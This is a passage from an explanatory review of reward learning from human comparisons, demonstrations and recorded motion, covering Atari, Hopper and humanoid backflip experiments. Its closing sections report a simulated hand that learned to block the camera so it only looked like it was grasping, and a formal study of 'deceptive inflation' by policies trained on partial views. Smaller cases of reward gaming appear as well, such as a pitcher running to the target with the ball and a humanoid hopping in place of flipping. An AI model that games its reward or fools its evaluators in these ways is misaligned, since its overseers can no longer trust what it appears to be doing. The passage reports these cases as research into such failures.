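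The real amount was probably lower, because an answer carries less information when the system can partly predict it. If the system can predict an answer with 90% confidence, the answer adds only 0.47 bits on average, even if the judge never makes a mistake. Allowing ties as a third answer raises the limit for each pair to 1.58 bits, but judges would have to use all three answers equally often to reach it.

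A recording of a movement contains far more data than a judgment between two clips. At the ordinary Hopper's rate, 1.5 seconds of movement is 188 steps of three torques each, or 564 numbers. But most of these numbers carry little information about the goal, because they reflect how one person happened to move and would differ on a second attempt. Two people with the same goal but different skill would also produce quite different recordings.

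A system that infers a reward function from demonstrations has to separate the demonstrator's goal from their skill. The β in the formula does this crudely, because it treats errors as random and bad movements as always less likely than good ones. But a beginner's errors are often systematic. Someone steering a robot arm with a keyboard may take the same awkward route every time, and the system will then learn that the route is desirable.

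Even skilled demonstrators don't always do what they want a robot to do. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier research in which people wanted a self-driving car to drive less aggressively than they did. A judge avoids this problem by evaluating the robot's own behavior.

### Nine Atari games

The most detailed comparison comes from Atari games. Ibarz and colleagues used recordings of an expert game tester playing three to nine rounds of each of nine games. They trained some policies only to imitate these recordings, some only on comparisons, and some on both.

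When the researchers used both demonstrations and comparisons, they first trained the policy to imitate the tester. They then trained a reward model on comparisons of the policy's early behavior, and continued training the policy with RL on the model's scores while collecting new comparisons. The system kept the tester's recordings in its training data throughout and continued to favor the tester's actions in the situations the recordings covered. In one version, it also generated comparisons automatically by pairing clips of the early policy with clips of the tester and marking the tester's as better.

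A program with access to the game's score gave most of the answers. The following table gives average scores with 6,800 of these synthetic comparisons. The last column is for the version with the additional automatic comparisons. The playing time is calculated from the length of the recordings.

| Game | Recorded play | Tester's average score | Comparisons alone | Comparisons and demonstrations |
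|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 43 min | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 12 min | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 47 min | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Hero | 37 min | 71,023 | not listed | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 20 min | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 |
| Pong | 20 min | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Private Eye | 12 min | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 |
| Q\*bert | 84 min | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
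| Seaquest | 64 min | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

Demonstrations mattered most in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Hero, which the researchers had added because a player who explores at random rarely scores points in them. In the first two, comparisons alone produced no progress. When no clip shows any progress, a judge has no reason to prefer one over another, and asking for more comparisons doesn't help. Recorded demonstrations get the policy to the parts of the game where comparisons become useful. A fifth of the recordings, usually a single round, was enough for a significant improvement.

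In Enduro, the demonstrations hurt performance. The tester was a relatively poor player, and a policy trained on comparisons alone scored more than twice as much. Training kept favoring the tester's actions, which held the policy back. When the researchers gradually phased out this preference, scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

Ibarz and his co-authors conclude that combining demonstrations with comparisons works better than using either alone, but their results show a clearer advantage over imitation than over comparisons alone. The combination beat pure imitation in seven games according to the paper's abstract, or eight according to its results section, and in six of them it did so even with the fewest comparisons, 1,133. The table gives scores for both the combination and comparisons alone in six games. Adding demonstrations raised the score in two,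 made no difference in one and lowered it in three, although some of these differences may be due to chance because each average comes from only three runs. So the advantage of combining the two came largely from games that are hard to explore.

The table also shows that the policy outperformed its demonstrator in Pong, Enduro and Breakout, which pure imitation can't be expected to achieve. In the other six games, however, even the combination scored well below the tester, and in Montezuma's Revenge it reached less than a tenth of the tester's score.

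The group also estimated the human time each method required. At 750 answers an hour, 6,800 comparisons take about nine hours and 1,133 take an hour and a half, while the tester's recordings took between 12 and 84 minutes per game. In their experiments, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. The recording times don't include how long the tester took to become good at the games, and for a robot like the Hopper there may be no such expert to hire.

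Contractors did the judging in some of the combined runs. Their answers worked about as well as the program's in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, partly because the contractors tried to help. They preferred clips in which the player seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and the policy learned to repeat fruitless behavior that resembled exploration. In Montezuma's Revenge they voted against dying, which the game does not penalize, and the policy became passive.

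A judge can therefore fail to lead a learner toward the goal in stages. The person who taught the backflip presumably succeeded, but in a much simpler environment, where the Hopper could do part of a flip by chance. Demonstrations guided exploration in these games more consistently than judging did.

### Doing better than a poor demonstrator

Pure imitation fails when the demonstrations are bad. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) made use of bad demonstrations by ranking them. Their method, T-REX, takes recordings sorted from worst to best and trains a reward model to give higher totals to higher-ranked recordings, using the same formula and loss as in 2017. If faster attempts always rank higher, the model may learn to reward speed, including speeds that no recording reaches. A policy trained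 on this reward can then outperform the best demonstration.

The researchers tried this on the Half-Cheetah, the Hopper and the four-legged Ant. To get demonstrations, they trained a policy on the true reward and recorded it at regular intervals during training, so the performances ranged from helpless to fairly competent. They kept only the worst recordings, between 9 and 40 depending on the test, and ranked them by their true reward. They cut 5,000 random pairs of 50-step clips from each set and labeled the clip from the higher-ranked recording as better. Some labels must have been wrong, since the lower-ranked recording can contain the better clip.

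The next table shows how far the robots travelled. For comparison, it includes GAIL, an imitation method that trains a second network to tell the robot's movements from the demonstrator's and rewards the robot when that network fails.

| Robot and recordings used | Best demonstration | GAIL | T-REX | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, worst 9 | 12.5 | 7.4 | 46.9 | 199.1 |
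| Half-Cheetah, worst 12 | 45.0 | 8.4 | 61.6 | 199.1 |
| Half-Cheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 26.3 | 143.4 | 199.1 |
| Hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 8.1 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, worst 12 | 5.4 | 11.0 | 10.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, worst 18 | 8.0 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 15.9 |
| Ant, worst 12 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 182.2 |
| Ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 182.2 |

Trained on nine ranked recordings of poor performance, the Hopper went about four times as far as in the best recording, and nearly as far as a robot trained on the true reward. A ranking of nine recordings carries at most 18.5 bits, far less than the 640 bits of the backflip answers. It was enough because the recordings already contained the movements, so the ranking only had to show what counted as improvement.

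GAIL, an imitation method, beat the best demonstration in all three Hopper tests and did slightly better than T-REX in one of them. These results also weaken a common argument against demonstrations. Brown and colleagues explain that imitation methods usually can't beat the demonstrator because they look for a reward function that makes the demonstrator look nearly perfect. On the Half-Cheetah, GAIL did worse than the best demonstration every time, as Brown and colleagues would predict.

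T-REX failed on the Ant when trained on 40 recordings. The robot travelled 54.6 in the best recording but only 7.3 after training, because the learned reward matched the true one poorly. A simpler imitation method reached 26.6. A reward model trained on rankings may learn the wrong feature, since any feature that happens to change along with the ranking will fit.

A robot trained this way also keeps some of the demonstrator's style. The worst Half-Cheetah recordings showed a crawl, and the robot learned to crawl faster rather than run upright. With better recordings, its gait improved.

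T-REX collects all of its comparisons before training begins, an approach that had led to poor reward models in 2017. It probably works on the Half-Cheetah and the Hopper because T-REX's recordings cover a range of skill, whereas the early comparisons in 2017 all showed an untrained policy. In Pong, however, the policy learned to prolong games without winning or losing by much, as happened in 2017.

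No person demonstrated or judged anything in the robot experiments, so they don't show that people could produce useful recordings of a Hopper. Ranking the recordings seems to be the easier part, since the Hopper results held up with around 15% of the pairs in the wrong order. The researchers also tried skipping the ranking and assuming that later recordings were better than earlier ones, and most of the results were about as good.

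People took part only in the Atari tests. Crowd workers watched pairs of recordings and picked the better player. Their majority choices were right 59% to 88% of the time, depending on the game. Policies trained on these choices still beat the best recording in five of eight games. In a separate test, the recordings came from human beginners and were ranked by game score. The policies beat the best beginner in three of five games, but scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge.

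Brown's group needed at most 66 comparisons per game, because each game had only 12 recordings to rank. They compared their results with those of the 2018 Atari experiments, which used 3,400 comparisons and much better demonstrations. T-REX scored higher in three of the seven games that both papers tested. The comparison is rough, because T-REX used a different RL algorithm and its figures come from the best of three runs. Still, it suggests that a few dozen judgments about whole recordings can sometimes replace thousands about short clips.

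### Six kinds of simulated feedback

Most of these experiments gave one kind of teaching an advantage in quantity or quality. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tried to make conditions more equal. They generated six kinds of feedback from datasets of 10,000 clips or other items. The ten tasks included the Hopper, the Half-Cheetah and simulated highway driving. They trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback, froze it, and used it to train a policy.

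The six types of feedback were comparisons, demonstrations, ratings from 1 to 10, corrections of a clip, scores for groups of similar moments, and comparisons between such groups. The demonstrations came from policies that had already mastered the task, and the system treated each as a comparison in which the expert's movement was preferred to a random one.

No kind of feedback was best on every task. Scores for groups of similar moments and comparisons between those groups generally worked best, but demonstrations worked best on the Swimmer. On each task, some other kind of feedback did at least about as well as ordinary comparisons. Metz and colleagues see this as a challenge to the "presumed superiority of comparative feedback". But a program gave all the feedback, and people may find some kinds much harder to give than others. The researchers say that scores for groups of moments would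 be difficult to collect from people.

On the Humanoid, a simulated robot with a human shape, the reward models trained on demonstrations gave scores that matched the true reward poorly, yet the resulting policies were almost as good as the experts. A model that has learned only to distinguish expert from random movement may score everything in between wrongly and still improve the policy. On the Ant, the scores matched the true reward well, but the policies were mediocre.

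When Metz's group added errors to the feedback, performance dropped more for the reward models trained on ratings and comparisons than for those trained on demonstrations. This is weak evidence that demonstrations are more robust in practice, because the researchers simulated bad demonstrations by adding random noise to an expert's recordings, which they admit is simplistic. A person who can't make a Hopper hop will produce a recording unlike an expert's with noise added.

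Averaging the reward models from all six kinds of feedback did as well as the best single kind on the Half-Cheetah, but no better than the average of the single kinds on the Walker. In smaller preliminary tests on the Half-Cheetah, every pair that left out corrections, which had worked worst, did better than either kind alone. Adding poor feedback to good feedback can therefore make the result worse, as demonstrations did in Enduro.

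### Demonstrating first and judging afterwards

If a demonstration is informative but imprecise, and a comparison is precise but contains little information, it makes sense to start with demonstrations and finish with comparisons. Jeon's group tested this by letting a simulated system choose which kind of feedback to request next, based on how much it estimated each would reduce its uncertainty about the reward. Demonstrations were the best choice early on, and comparisons were better later. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) includes a theorem that this order is the most efficient, given certain assumptions about how people demonstrate and choose.

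Palan's group had already built DemPref, a system that works in this order. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, such as a car's speed and its distance from the middle of the lane, so it only has to learn the weights. At first, it treats all possible weights as equally likely. A demonstration makes some weights much more likely than others. The system then chooses pairs of movements for the person to compare, picking those that should rule out the most remaining possibilities. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) develops the same method, using a demonstration for a rough first estimate and comparisons to refine it.

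In simulation, a program supplied both the demonstrations and the answers to the comparisons. The system learned the weights from one demonstration and ten comparisons. Without the demonstration, it needed 30 comparisons to learn them equally well on a driving task, 35 on landing a spacecraft, and 20 on reaching with a robot arm. One demonstration replaced 10 to 25 comparisons. These problems had only three or four features, so the figures don't apply to the 2017 reward models, which had thousands of weights.

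Three demonstrations worked better than one for the spacecraft, and at first for the car, but worse for the robot arm, where good demonstrations were harder to produce. Several poor demonstrations made the system more confident in the wrong weights, which the comparisons then had to correct. The researchers also tried keeping the demonstration as an extra option in every question. This helped more when the demonstration was poor, because the person could easily find something better.

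Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used the same order on a far larger scale in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They first trained language models to imitate human-written summaries of online posts. They then collected about 65,000 human comparisons of summaries, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train the language models further with RL. Readers preferred the result to the human-written summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only been trained to imitate. This is strong evidence that training on human judgments can make a system better than its demonstrators. But every model trained on comparisons had first learned from demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show what comparisons could have achieved alone.

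Palan and colleagues also ran the only one of these experiments in which people taught a real robot. Fifteen participants trained a Fetch, a mobile robot with a seven-joint arm, to reach for a target while avoiding a block and staying close to the table. Each participant taught it in two ways. In one, they gave five demonstrations by steering the arm with a keyboard, and the system inferred a reward function from them. In the other, they gave one demonstration and answered 15 comparisons. The researchers trained policies on the learned rewards in a simulator, then ran them on the real robot with the target and block in a slightly different arrangement. Training the robot took each participant about 30 minutes.

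Participants thought that the robot trained with comparisons did the task better, and they would rather use that system again. Both differences were statistically significant. The researchers had chosen the amounts of feedback so that a simulated teacher would do about equally well with either system. The gap therefore probably arose because people using a keyboard demonstrate differently from a simulated teacher, though the new arrangement also mattered. Many participants struggled to control the arm. Some of the robots trained only on demonstrations never reached for the target, because the system had put too much weight on avoiding the block.

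The study had no group that used comparisons alone, so it doesn't show whether the one demonstration was worth giving. Participants also didn't find the combined system significantly easier to use. The computer took about 45 seconds to work out each question, or about 11 minutes for all 15, and one participant found it hard to tell what the two movements were meant to test.

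## Backflips learned from recorded human motion

The people in Palan's study struggled to demonstrate because they had to steer a robot arm with a keyboard. When a robot has a body like a person's, someone can instead do the movement while cameras record it, and the robot can learn from the recording. Researchers have taught both simulated and real humanoids to flip this way, so a backflip can be demonstrated for at least some bodies.

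### Tracking a recorded backflip

Much of this work builds on *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018), which trained a simulated humanoid to copy a motion-capture clip of a person doing a backflip. The clip lasts 1.75 seconds and gives the pose of the body at each moment, but not the forces that produced it. So the humanoid has to learn by trial and error how hard to push off and when to tuck. It gets more reward the more closely its body matches the clip.

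The humanoid is 1.62 metres tall, weighs 45 kilograms and has 34 degrees of freedom. Thirty times a second, the policy chooses a target angle for each joint, and a simple controller turns the targets into torques. The policy also receives a number that shows how far through the clip it should be. The reward for one step is

reward = 0.65 × pose + 0.10 × joint speed + 0.15 × hands and feet + 0.10 × center of mass

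Each part is a score between 0 and 1, calculated as exp(−k × sum of squared errors). The constant k sets how quickly the score falls as the error grows. The errors in this table are made up to show the scale.

| Part | k | Example error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 2 | One joint is off by 0.3 radians (17 degrees) | 0.84 |
| Joint speed | 0.1 | One joint is off by 2 radians per second | 0.67 |
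| Hands and feet | 40 | One foot is 10 cm out of place | 0.67 |
| Center of mass | 10 | The center of mass is 10 cm out of place | 0.90 |

When all four errors occur together, the reward is 0.80. The formula contains nothing specific to backflips. Peng and colleagues used the same formula and weights for walking, cartwheels and martial-arts kicks, and changed only the clip. They still had to design this general reward by hand and choose its weights with some care.

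The trained humanoid did the backflip and received 0.729 of the maximum reward, compared with 0.985 for walking and 0.485 for a front flip. These scores measure how closely the movement followed the clip, so they don't show how often the humanoid landed. Peng and colleagues trained the backflip three times from different random starting points and got consistent results.

Training took 72 million steps, or about 667 hours of simulated time, nearly ten times as much as the Hopper needed. A typical skill took about two days on a computer with eight processor cores. The human contribution is harder to compare. The recording is shorter than two of the clips in the 2017 comparisons combined, but making it required someone who could do a backflip in a room full of equipment. The researchers avoided making their own recordings by taking them from public collections, then processed them by hand to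 fit the simulated body.

Copying a recorded movement may not be enough when the goal is something other than the movement itself. When the humanoid learned a baseball pitch from a recording alone, it hit a randomly placed target in only 5% of attempts. Adding a reward for hitting the target raised this to 75%. With only the target reward, it succeeded in 93% of attempts, but by running up to the target with the ball instead of throwing it. A backflip doesn't have this problem, because the movement is the goal.

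### Starting in mid-air

*DeepMimic* also used the recording to set the starting point of each training attempt. The humanoid began at a random moment of the clip, in the same pose as the person and moving at the same speed, a method the researchers call reference state initialization. Some attempts therefore began upside down in mid-air, already rotating, so the humanoid only had to finish the turn and land.

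They also ended an attempt whenever the torso or head touched the ground, and gave no reward for the remaining time. They then trained policies without one or the other of these features. To test the trained policies, they started every attempt from the same pose and did not end it after a fall.

| Movement | Both features | Without starts along the clip | Without early endings |
|---|---|---|---|
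| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.730 | 0.379 |
| Side flip | 0.823 | 0.717 | 0.355 |
| Spin kick | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.358 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.974 |

Without early endings, the backflip's score fell by about half. A humanoid that has fallen can still earn some reward by imitating the movements on the ground, and training can get stuck on that behavior. The drop shows how strong a hint Christiano and colleagues withheld from their robots by removing early endings.

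When training attempts did not start from points along the clip, the score fell by only 8%, but the humanoid never learned to flip and instead made a small backward hop and stayed upright. The researchers discovered this by watching the movement. From the score alone, they would have expected a slightly worse backflip. The hop probably scored well because, like a backflip, it begins with a crouch and ends with a landing. Nayak's four-legged robots exploited a tracking reward in much the same way. A person comparing two clips would be unlikely to mistake a hop for a flip.

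Peng and colleagues explain why the humanoid got stuck. A jump that ends in a crash earns less reward than staying on the ground, so jumping earns more only if the policy can already land. But if every attempt starts from standing, the policy can't learn to land until it has learned to jump. It also gets no reward for turning over in the air until it happens to do so, and most takeoffs don't lead to that. Starting some attempts in mid-air lets the policy learn the landing first.

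The recording therefore supplied both a goal and places to start exploring. With the goal alone, the robot learned only a hop. A judge can also help the robot explore by leading it through stages, whereas the tracking reward stays the same throughout training.

People can choose useful starting states without a recording. Jian's four-legged robot also began some of its backflip attempts in mid-air. Someone teaching the Hopper by comparisons could likewise start it in the air, rotating backward, without knowing how it would get there. This might reduce the number of comparisons needed to get it off the ground, though it works only in a simulator that can start from any chosen state.

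### Backflips from YouTube

Motion capture needs special equipment, and some activities are very hard to record with it. In *SFV*, Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018) used ordinary YouTube videos instead. A simulated humanoid learned more than 20 skills, each from a single clip, including two backflips from clips about two seconds long.

A video is flat, so the system first has to estimate the body's position in three dimensions. The researchers used two existing networks, one to locate the joints in the image and another to estimate the three-dimensional pose. Both failed on upside-down people because their training pictures mostly showed people standing upright. The researchers solved this by adding copies of the training pictures rotated to random angles.

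The networks estimate the pose separately for each frame, so small errors make the body jitter or suddenly change position. An extra step finds a smooth movement that matches both networks' estimates as closely as possible. With this step, the score for a front flip rose from 0.403 to 0.708. The score measures how well the humanoid followed the estimated movement, not the original video, so the increase shows only that the smoothed movement was easier to follow.

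Even the smoothed movement contained errors, so its poses weren't always good places to start an attempt. A joint might be moving impossibly fast, for example. The researchers therefore trained a second learner to choose the starting states. It began with poses from the video and adjusted them toward states that led to more reward. Averaged over three runs, the backflip scored 0.086 when every attempt started at the beginning, 0.602 with starts taken directly from the estimated movement, and 0.741 with learned starts. These scores aren't comparable with those in *DeepMimic*, where the failed backflip got 0.730, but in both papers the humanoid failed to learn the flip when every attempt started at the beginning.

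The better backflip took 146 million steps, twice as many as in *DeepMimic*. The videos had to show one person and be filmed with a nearly still camera, and the researchers cut each one down to the relevant movement. When the networks estimated a pose incorrectly, the humanoid learned the mistake. In one kick, they failed to detect the extension of the person's leg. Still, Peng and colleagues greatly reduced what the teacher has to provide. The teacher only needs to find a video of someone else doing a backflip, and doesn't need to do one or own any equipment.

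### Flips on real humanoids

A simulated body can have stronger motors than any real robot, and it never breaks. According to *ZEST*, a 2026 paper from the RAI Institute and Boston Dynamics, work in computer graphics often ignores limits on torque and speed. Ignoring them makes learning easier, but many acrobatic movements become impossible once the limits apply. *ASAP* (2025) identifies the difference between simulated and real physics as the main obstacle to transferring such skills to real robots.

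*ASAP* ran the trained policies on a real robot, recorded what happened, and learned a correction that makes the simulator behave more like the robot. KungfuBot, another 2025 system, filtered and corrected recordings of human movements before a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, learned kung-fu strikes and acrobatic dance from them. In *BeyondMimic*, Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025) criticize both systems for being limited to short, single movements. They add that *ASAP* needs a separate correction for each movement and that these corrections tend to fit only the movement they came from.

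*BeyondMimic* keeps the main ideas of *DeepMimic* and uses the same settings for every recording, including some that last several minutes. The system divides each recording into one-second sections and starts more attempts in the sections where the robot has been failing. An attempt ends when the robot's height or tilt differs too much from the recording. This rule suits acrobatics better than the Hopper's usual limit on tilt, because a robot that is upside down at the right moment is still following the recording. Liao's group used the method to teach a real humanoid cartwheels, jumping spins and sprints.

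In *OmniXtreme*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy that made a real G1 do flips, breakdancing and other acrobatics. They first trained one policy for each recorded movement, then trained a larger network to reproduce the actions of all these policies. Finally, they added a small network that corrects the larger network's actions, and trained it with a more realistic model of the motors.

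The last step deals with hard braking, which was not a problem in the simulated flips. A motor that brakes hard feeds power back into the robot, which can trigger a protective shutdown or overheat the motor. Wang's group therefore penalized strongly negative motor power, whereas OpenAI's handwritten backflip reward encouraged the Hopper to increase motor power.

In *ZEST*, Sleiman, Li and colleagues (2026) used recordings, single-camera videos and animations to train three robots. Atlas, Boston Dynamics' full-size humanoid, learned a cartwheel, a forward roll and part of a breakdance from the recordings. Each skill took about ten hours of training on one graphics processor. The simulator at first supported the robot with an artificial force during movements with large rotations, then gradually removed the force as the robot improved.

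These results are much stronger evidence that a recorded movement can teach a robot acrobatics than a simulated flip would be. They are less informative about reliability. Sleiman and colleagues report "consistent success" over multiple trials on real robots, and Wang's group describe their flips as successful, but neither description gives a failure rate. Both teams included people from the companies that make the robots, so a group without detailed knowledge of the motors might find the last step, from simulator to robot, harder.

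### Fitting human motion to a robot

A humanoid robot's limb lengths and joint limits differ from a person's, and the G1 has only 29 degrees of freedom. If the robot copies the actor's joint angles, its feet may sink into the floor or its arms may pass through its body. Researchers therefore fit the movement to the robot before training, a step called retargeting.

*RoboMoCap* (2026) compares three methods of fitting recorded human movement to the G1, using about 18 hours of recordings. The test checked the geometry of the fitted movements, not whether a robot could perform them. PHC passed on 79.6% of the clips and OmniRetarget on 53.6%. GMR passed on only 7.4% because it left part of the robot below the ground in 72.5% of frames.

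Wang's group also used GMR to prepare the movements for *OmniXtreme*, including the flips that the real G1 performed. A fitted movement can therefore contain many geometric errors and still be good enough to learn from. The simulator doesn't let a foot pass through the floor, so the policy has to find a physically possible movement close to the fitted one.

A movement with few geometric errors can also be hard to follow. In *Human2Humanoid* (2026), PHC had the lowest average for one kind of foot-contact error, but robots trained on its movements failed much more often on several difficult ones. When a movement came close to a joint's limit, PHC could suddenly switch to a different pose, which no robot can follow. *Retargeting Matters* (2025), which presents GMR, reports tests on 21 movements, and on seven of them the robot's performance depended strongly on the fitting method. Both papers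 favor the method they introduce, so the exact ranking is less important than the finding that the same human demonstration can succeed or fail depending on how it is fitted to the robot.

Turning recorded human motion into robot movements is taking less work. *BeyondRetarget* (2026) describes a network that turns single-camera video into movements for the G1 without first reconstructing the human movement. Adapting the network to another robot takes about an hour on one graphics processor. The researchers did this for seven other robots, but all were humanoids.

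### A demonstration for the Hopper

A person can act out a backflip for Atlas or the G1 because each part of the robot corresponds to a part of the person. The 2017 paper's argument for judging holds for the Hopper if demonstrating means acting out the movement or steering the motors, but people can make demonstrations in other ways.

One way to make a demonstration without recording it is to animate it. In *DeepMimic*, a Tyrannosaurus with 55 degrees of freedom and a dragon with 79 learned to walk from an artist's animations, since neither had been recorded. Sleiman and colleagues used an animation to teach Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to do consecutive backflips, and the real robot performed them. This is the clearest evidence that a backflip demonstration doesn't require a human-shaped robot, because Spot's body is no closer to a human's than the Hopper's is.

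The Hopper would be easier to animate than any of these. Its pose takes only six numbers, including its position along the track. An animator could describe a flip with eight poses, or 48 numbers, and a program could fill in the movement between them. Nayak's experiment suggests that this could take minutes with a suitable tool, and that the animation doesn't have to obey the laws of physics exactly.

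A computer can also calculate the demonstration. In trajectory optimization, a program searches for a movement that satisfies the equations of physics and a set of written requirements. *OPT-Mimic* (2022) describes such a program, which took an average of 107 seconds to produce a "180-backflip" for Solo 8, a small four-legged robot. A policy then learned through RL to follow the movement. *Improved Performance on Moving-Mass Hopping Robots with Parallel Elasticity* (2019) applies the technique to a hopping robot, but for ordinary hops that lifted the foot 10 to 50 centimetres.

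Somebody has to write the requirements, which involves some of the same difficulties as writing a reward. But requirements may be easier to write, because an optimizer doesn't have to find a success by chance. It can take "one full turn, ending upright on the foot" as a condition and use the equations to work toward it. The search can still fail, particularly when the robot repeatedly makes and breaks contact with the ground.

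Even a recording of a person might give the Hopper a rough demonstration. The Hopper's torso, thigh, leg and foot form a chain like one side of a person's body. In a standing backflip both legs do roughly the same thing, so a side view gives one angle each for the hip, knee and ankle, along with the tilt of the torso. The match would be imperfect because the Hopper has no arms to add push at takeoff and its weight is distributed differently. *DeepMimic* gives some reason to think a demonstration can still work on a different body. Peng and colleagues copied a person's joint angles onto a simulated Atlas almost four times as heavy as their humanoid, and a new policy still learned the backflip. Atlas needed a new policy because the one trained on the lighter humanoid failed completely on it, with a score of 0.014.

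*Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques* (2025) is a case study of flips on a real robot even closer to human proportions, a 12-kilogram one-legged hopper whose thigh, calf and foot closely match those of a human leg. Despite the humanlike leg, the method relies on a written reward based on the motion of the whole body's mass rather than on a human demonstration.

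An animated or calculated flip for the Hopper therefore looks feasible, and with the right tool it might take less human time than 900 comparisons. It would also fix more of the movement in advance. An animator has to decide how deeply the Hopper crouches and when it bends its leg in the air, and the tracking reward then trains the policy to copy those choices, even if another way of flipping would suit the body better. The person who judged the clips in 2017 didn't have to make these decisions and could choose among the flips the policy found.

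## What the chosen tasks made easy

Dario Amodei, one of the 2017 researchers, said that the results were so far limited to very simple environments, according to The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer*. The simulated Hopper's backflip is simple in several ways, most of which made it easier to teach by comparison. Other researchers have worked on tasks that lack one or more of these advantages. They usually changed other things too, so their results indicate what can go wrong with harder tasks, but not how much any single advantage helped with the backflip.

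### Nothing hidden from the camera

The Hopper moves in a vertical plane, and the judge watches it from the side. It can't move toward or away from the camera, so the judge never has to guess at depth.

OpenAI had trouble with a task where depth mattered. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. This doesn't require any intention to deceive, because the judge voted for clips that looked like grasping, and covering the object was probably easier than picking it up. The researchers addressed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy for judges to estimate. They published a clip of the false grasp, but no figures on how often it happened or how well the hand grasped afterward.

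Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, cite this hand in a mathematical study of judges who see only part of a scene. In their model, the judge considers what might really be happening, given what is visible, and values a clip at

apparent value = sum of (probability of each possibility × total reward if it is true)

The training system treats the judge's answers as if the judge had seen everything. It therefore learns how good each behavior looks to the judge, and the policy whose behavior looks best scores highest.

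A made-up example shows how this could favor the false grasp. Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. When the hand covers the object, the judge thinks there is an 80% chance that the hand is holding it. One policy tries to grasp the object, succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise visibly drops it. Its true value is 0.6, but its apparent value is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Another policy just covers the object every time, which has a true value of 0 but an apparent value of 0.8, so training favors it.

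Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the judge overestimates the policy by more than they would overestimate the best possible policy. They also describe a less obvious failure, overjustification, in which the policy does its task less well in order to make a good impression. A hand that wasted time turning every object toward the camera would be an example. They prove that if what the judge sees depends only on what happens, with no randomness, a policy trained this way is either as good as possible or has at least one of these faults.

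The white lines improved the judge's view. Lang and colleagues also studied the case where the view stays the same but the system knows what the judge can see and will conclude from it. Sometimes the judge's answers then contain enough information to work out the true rewards. In other cases, even an unlimited number of answers leaves several possible sets of rewards, some of which would lead to very bad policies.

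### Success within two seconds

A 1.5-second clip is long enough to show whether the Hopper is turning over backward or the Half-Cheetah is running on one leg. The judge doesn't need to know what happened before or after it.

This is less true of Q\*bert, an Atari game in which the player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* reports that the system failed to learn to beat the first level from 5,500 human comparisons. With synthetic comparisons, it learned more slowly than ordinary RL but eventually came close to the same level. The system could therefore learn from clips of this length when a program compared them using the game's score. Christiano and colleagues suggest that people found the clips confusing and hard to evaluate. Only one run used human judges, so chance may have played a part.

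In DeepMind's post, Leike and colleagues wrote that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of the games, and named Breakout as well as Q\*bert. The paper is less negative about Breakout, where the system scored 20 with synthetic answers, or 50 with enough of them.

Longer clips were often easier to compare in the Atari games because they provided more context. But two clips of a long task may show different stages, and a judge can't easily say whether a robot putting down a plate is doing better than one picking up a fork. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* describes this problem in tasks such as setting a table with two plates, cutlery and a cup. The researchers showed judges complete attempts instead of clips.

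Complete attempts are also hard to judge because one may be faster and the other more careful. The researchers therefore let judges name the qualities that mattered, such as speed or neatness, and pick a winner for each. They report that this beat single overall verdicts and simple success-or-failure rewards by 38 percentage points across four real and two simulated tasks. The one-legged gait already involved two such qualities, speed and posture, but a judge could see both at once in any clip.

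The backflip and the gait also have no finishing point, because the robot repeats the movement until the episode ends. This matters because comparisons don't determine the zero point of the rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a task in which the learner loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If 2 points are added to every step, the learner gains 1 point per step instead. The predicted answers don't change, but the best policy is now to avoid the goal forever. In the paper's experiments with such tasks, the usual way of fitting rewards did extremely badly unless the researchers added a special fix. The 2017 experiments didn't need one because their episodes were all the same length, but a robot that has to finish a job would.

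### Exact measurements for the reward model

The Hopper's reward model received exact positions and speeds from the simulator. Tien, He and colleagues found in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) that exact measurements do not guarantee a good reward. One of their three tasks was the Reacher, which the 2017 team had taught successfully with 700 human comparisons. In the other two, a simulated robot arm had to feed a person with a spoon or scratch an itch on a person's arm.

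The reward models were trained on 52,326 synthetic comparisons between recordings of an expert policy. Varying amounts of random action were mixed into the policy, so its behavior ranged from skilled to incompetent. The table shows how well each reward model predicted comparisons it hadn't seen, and how often the trained robots succeeded.

| Task | Comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
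|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

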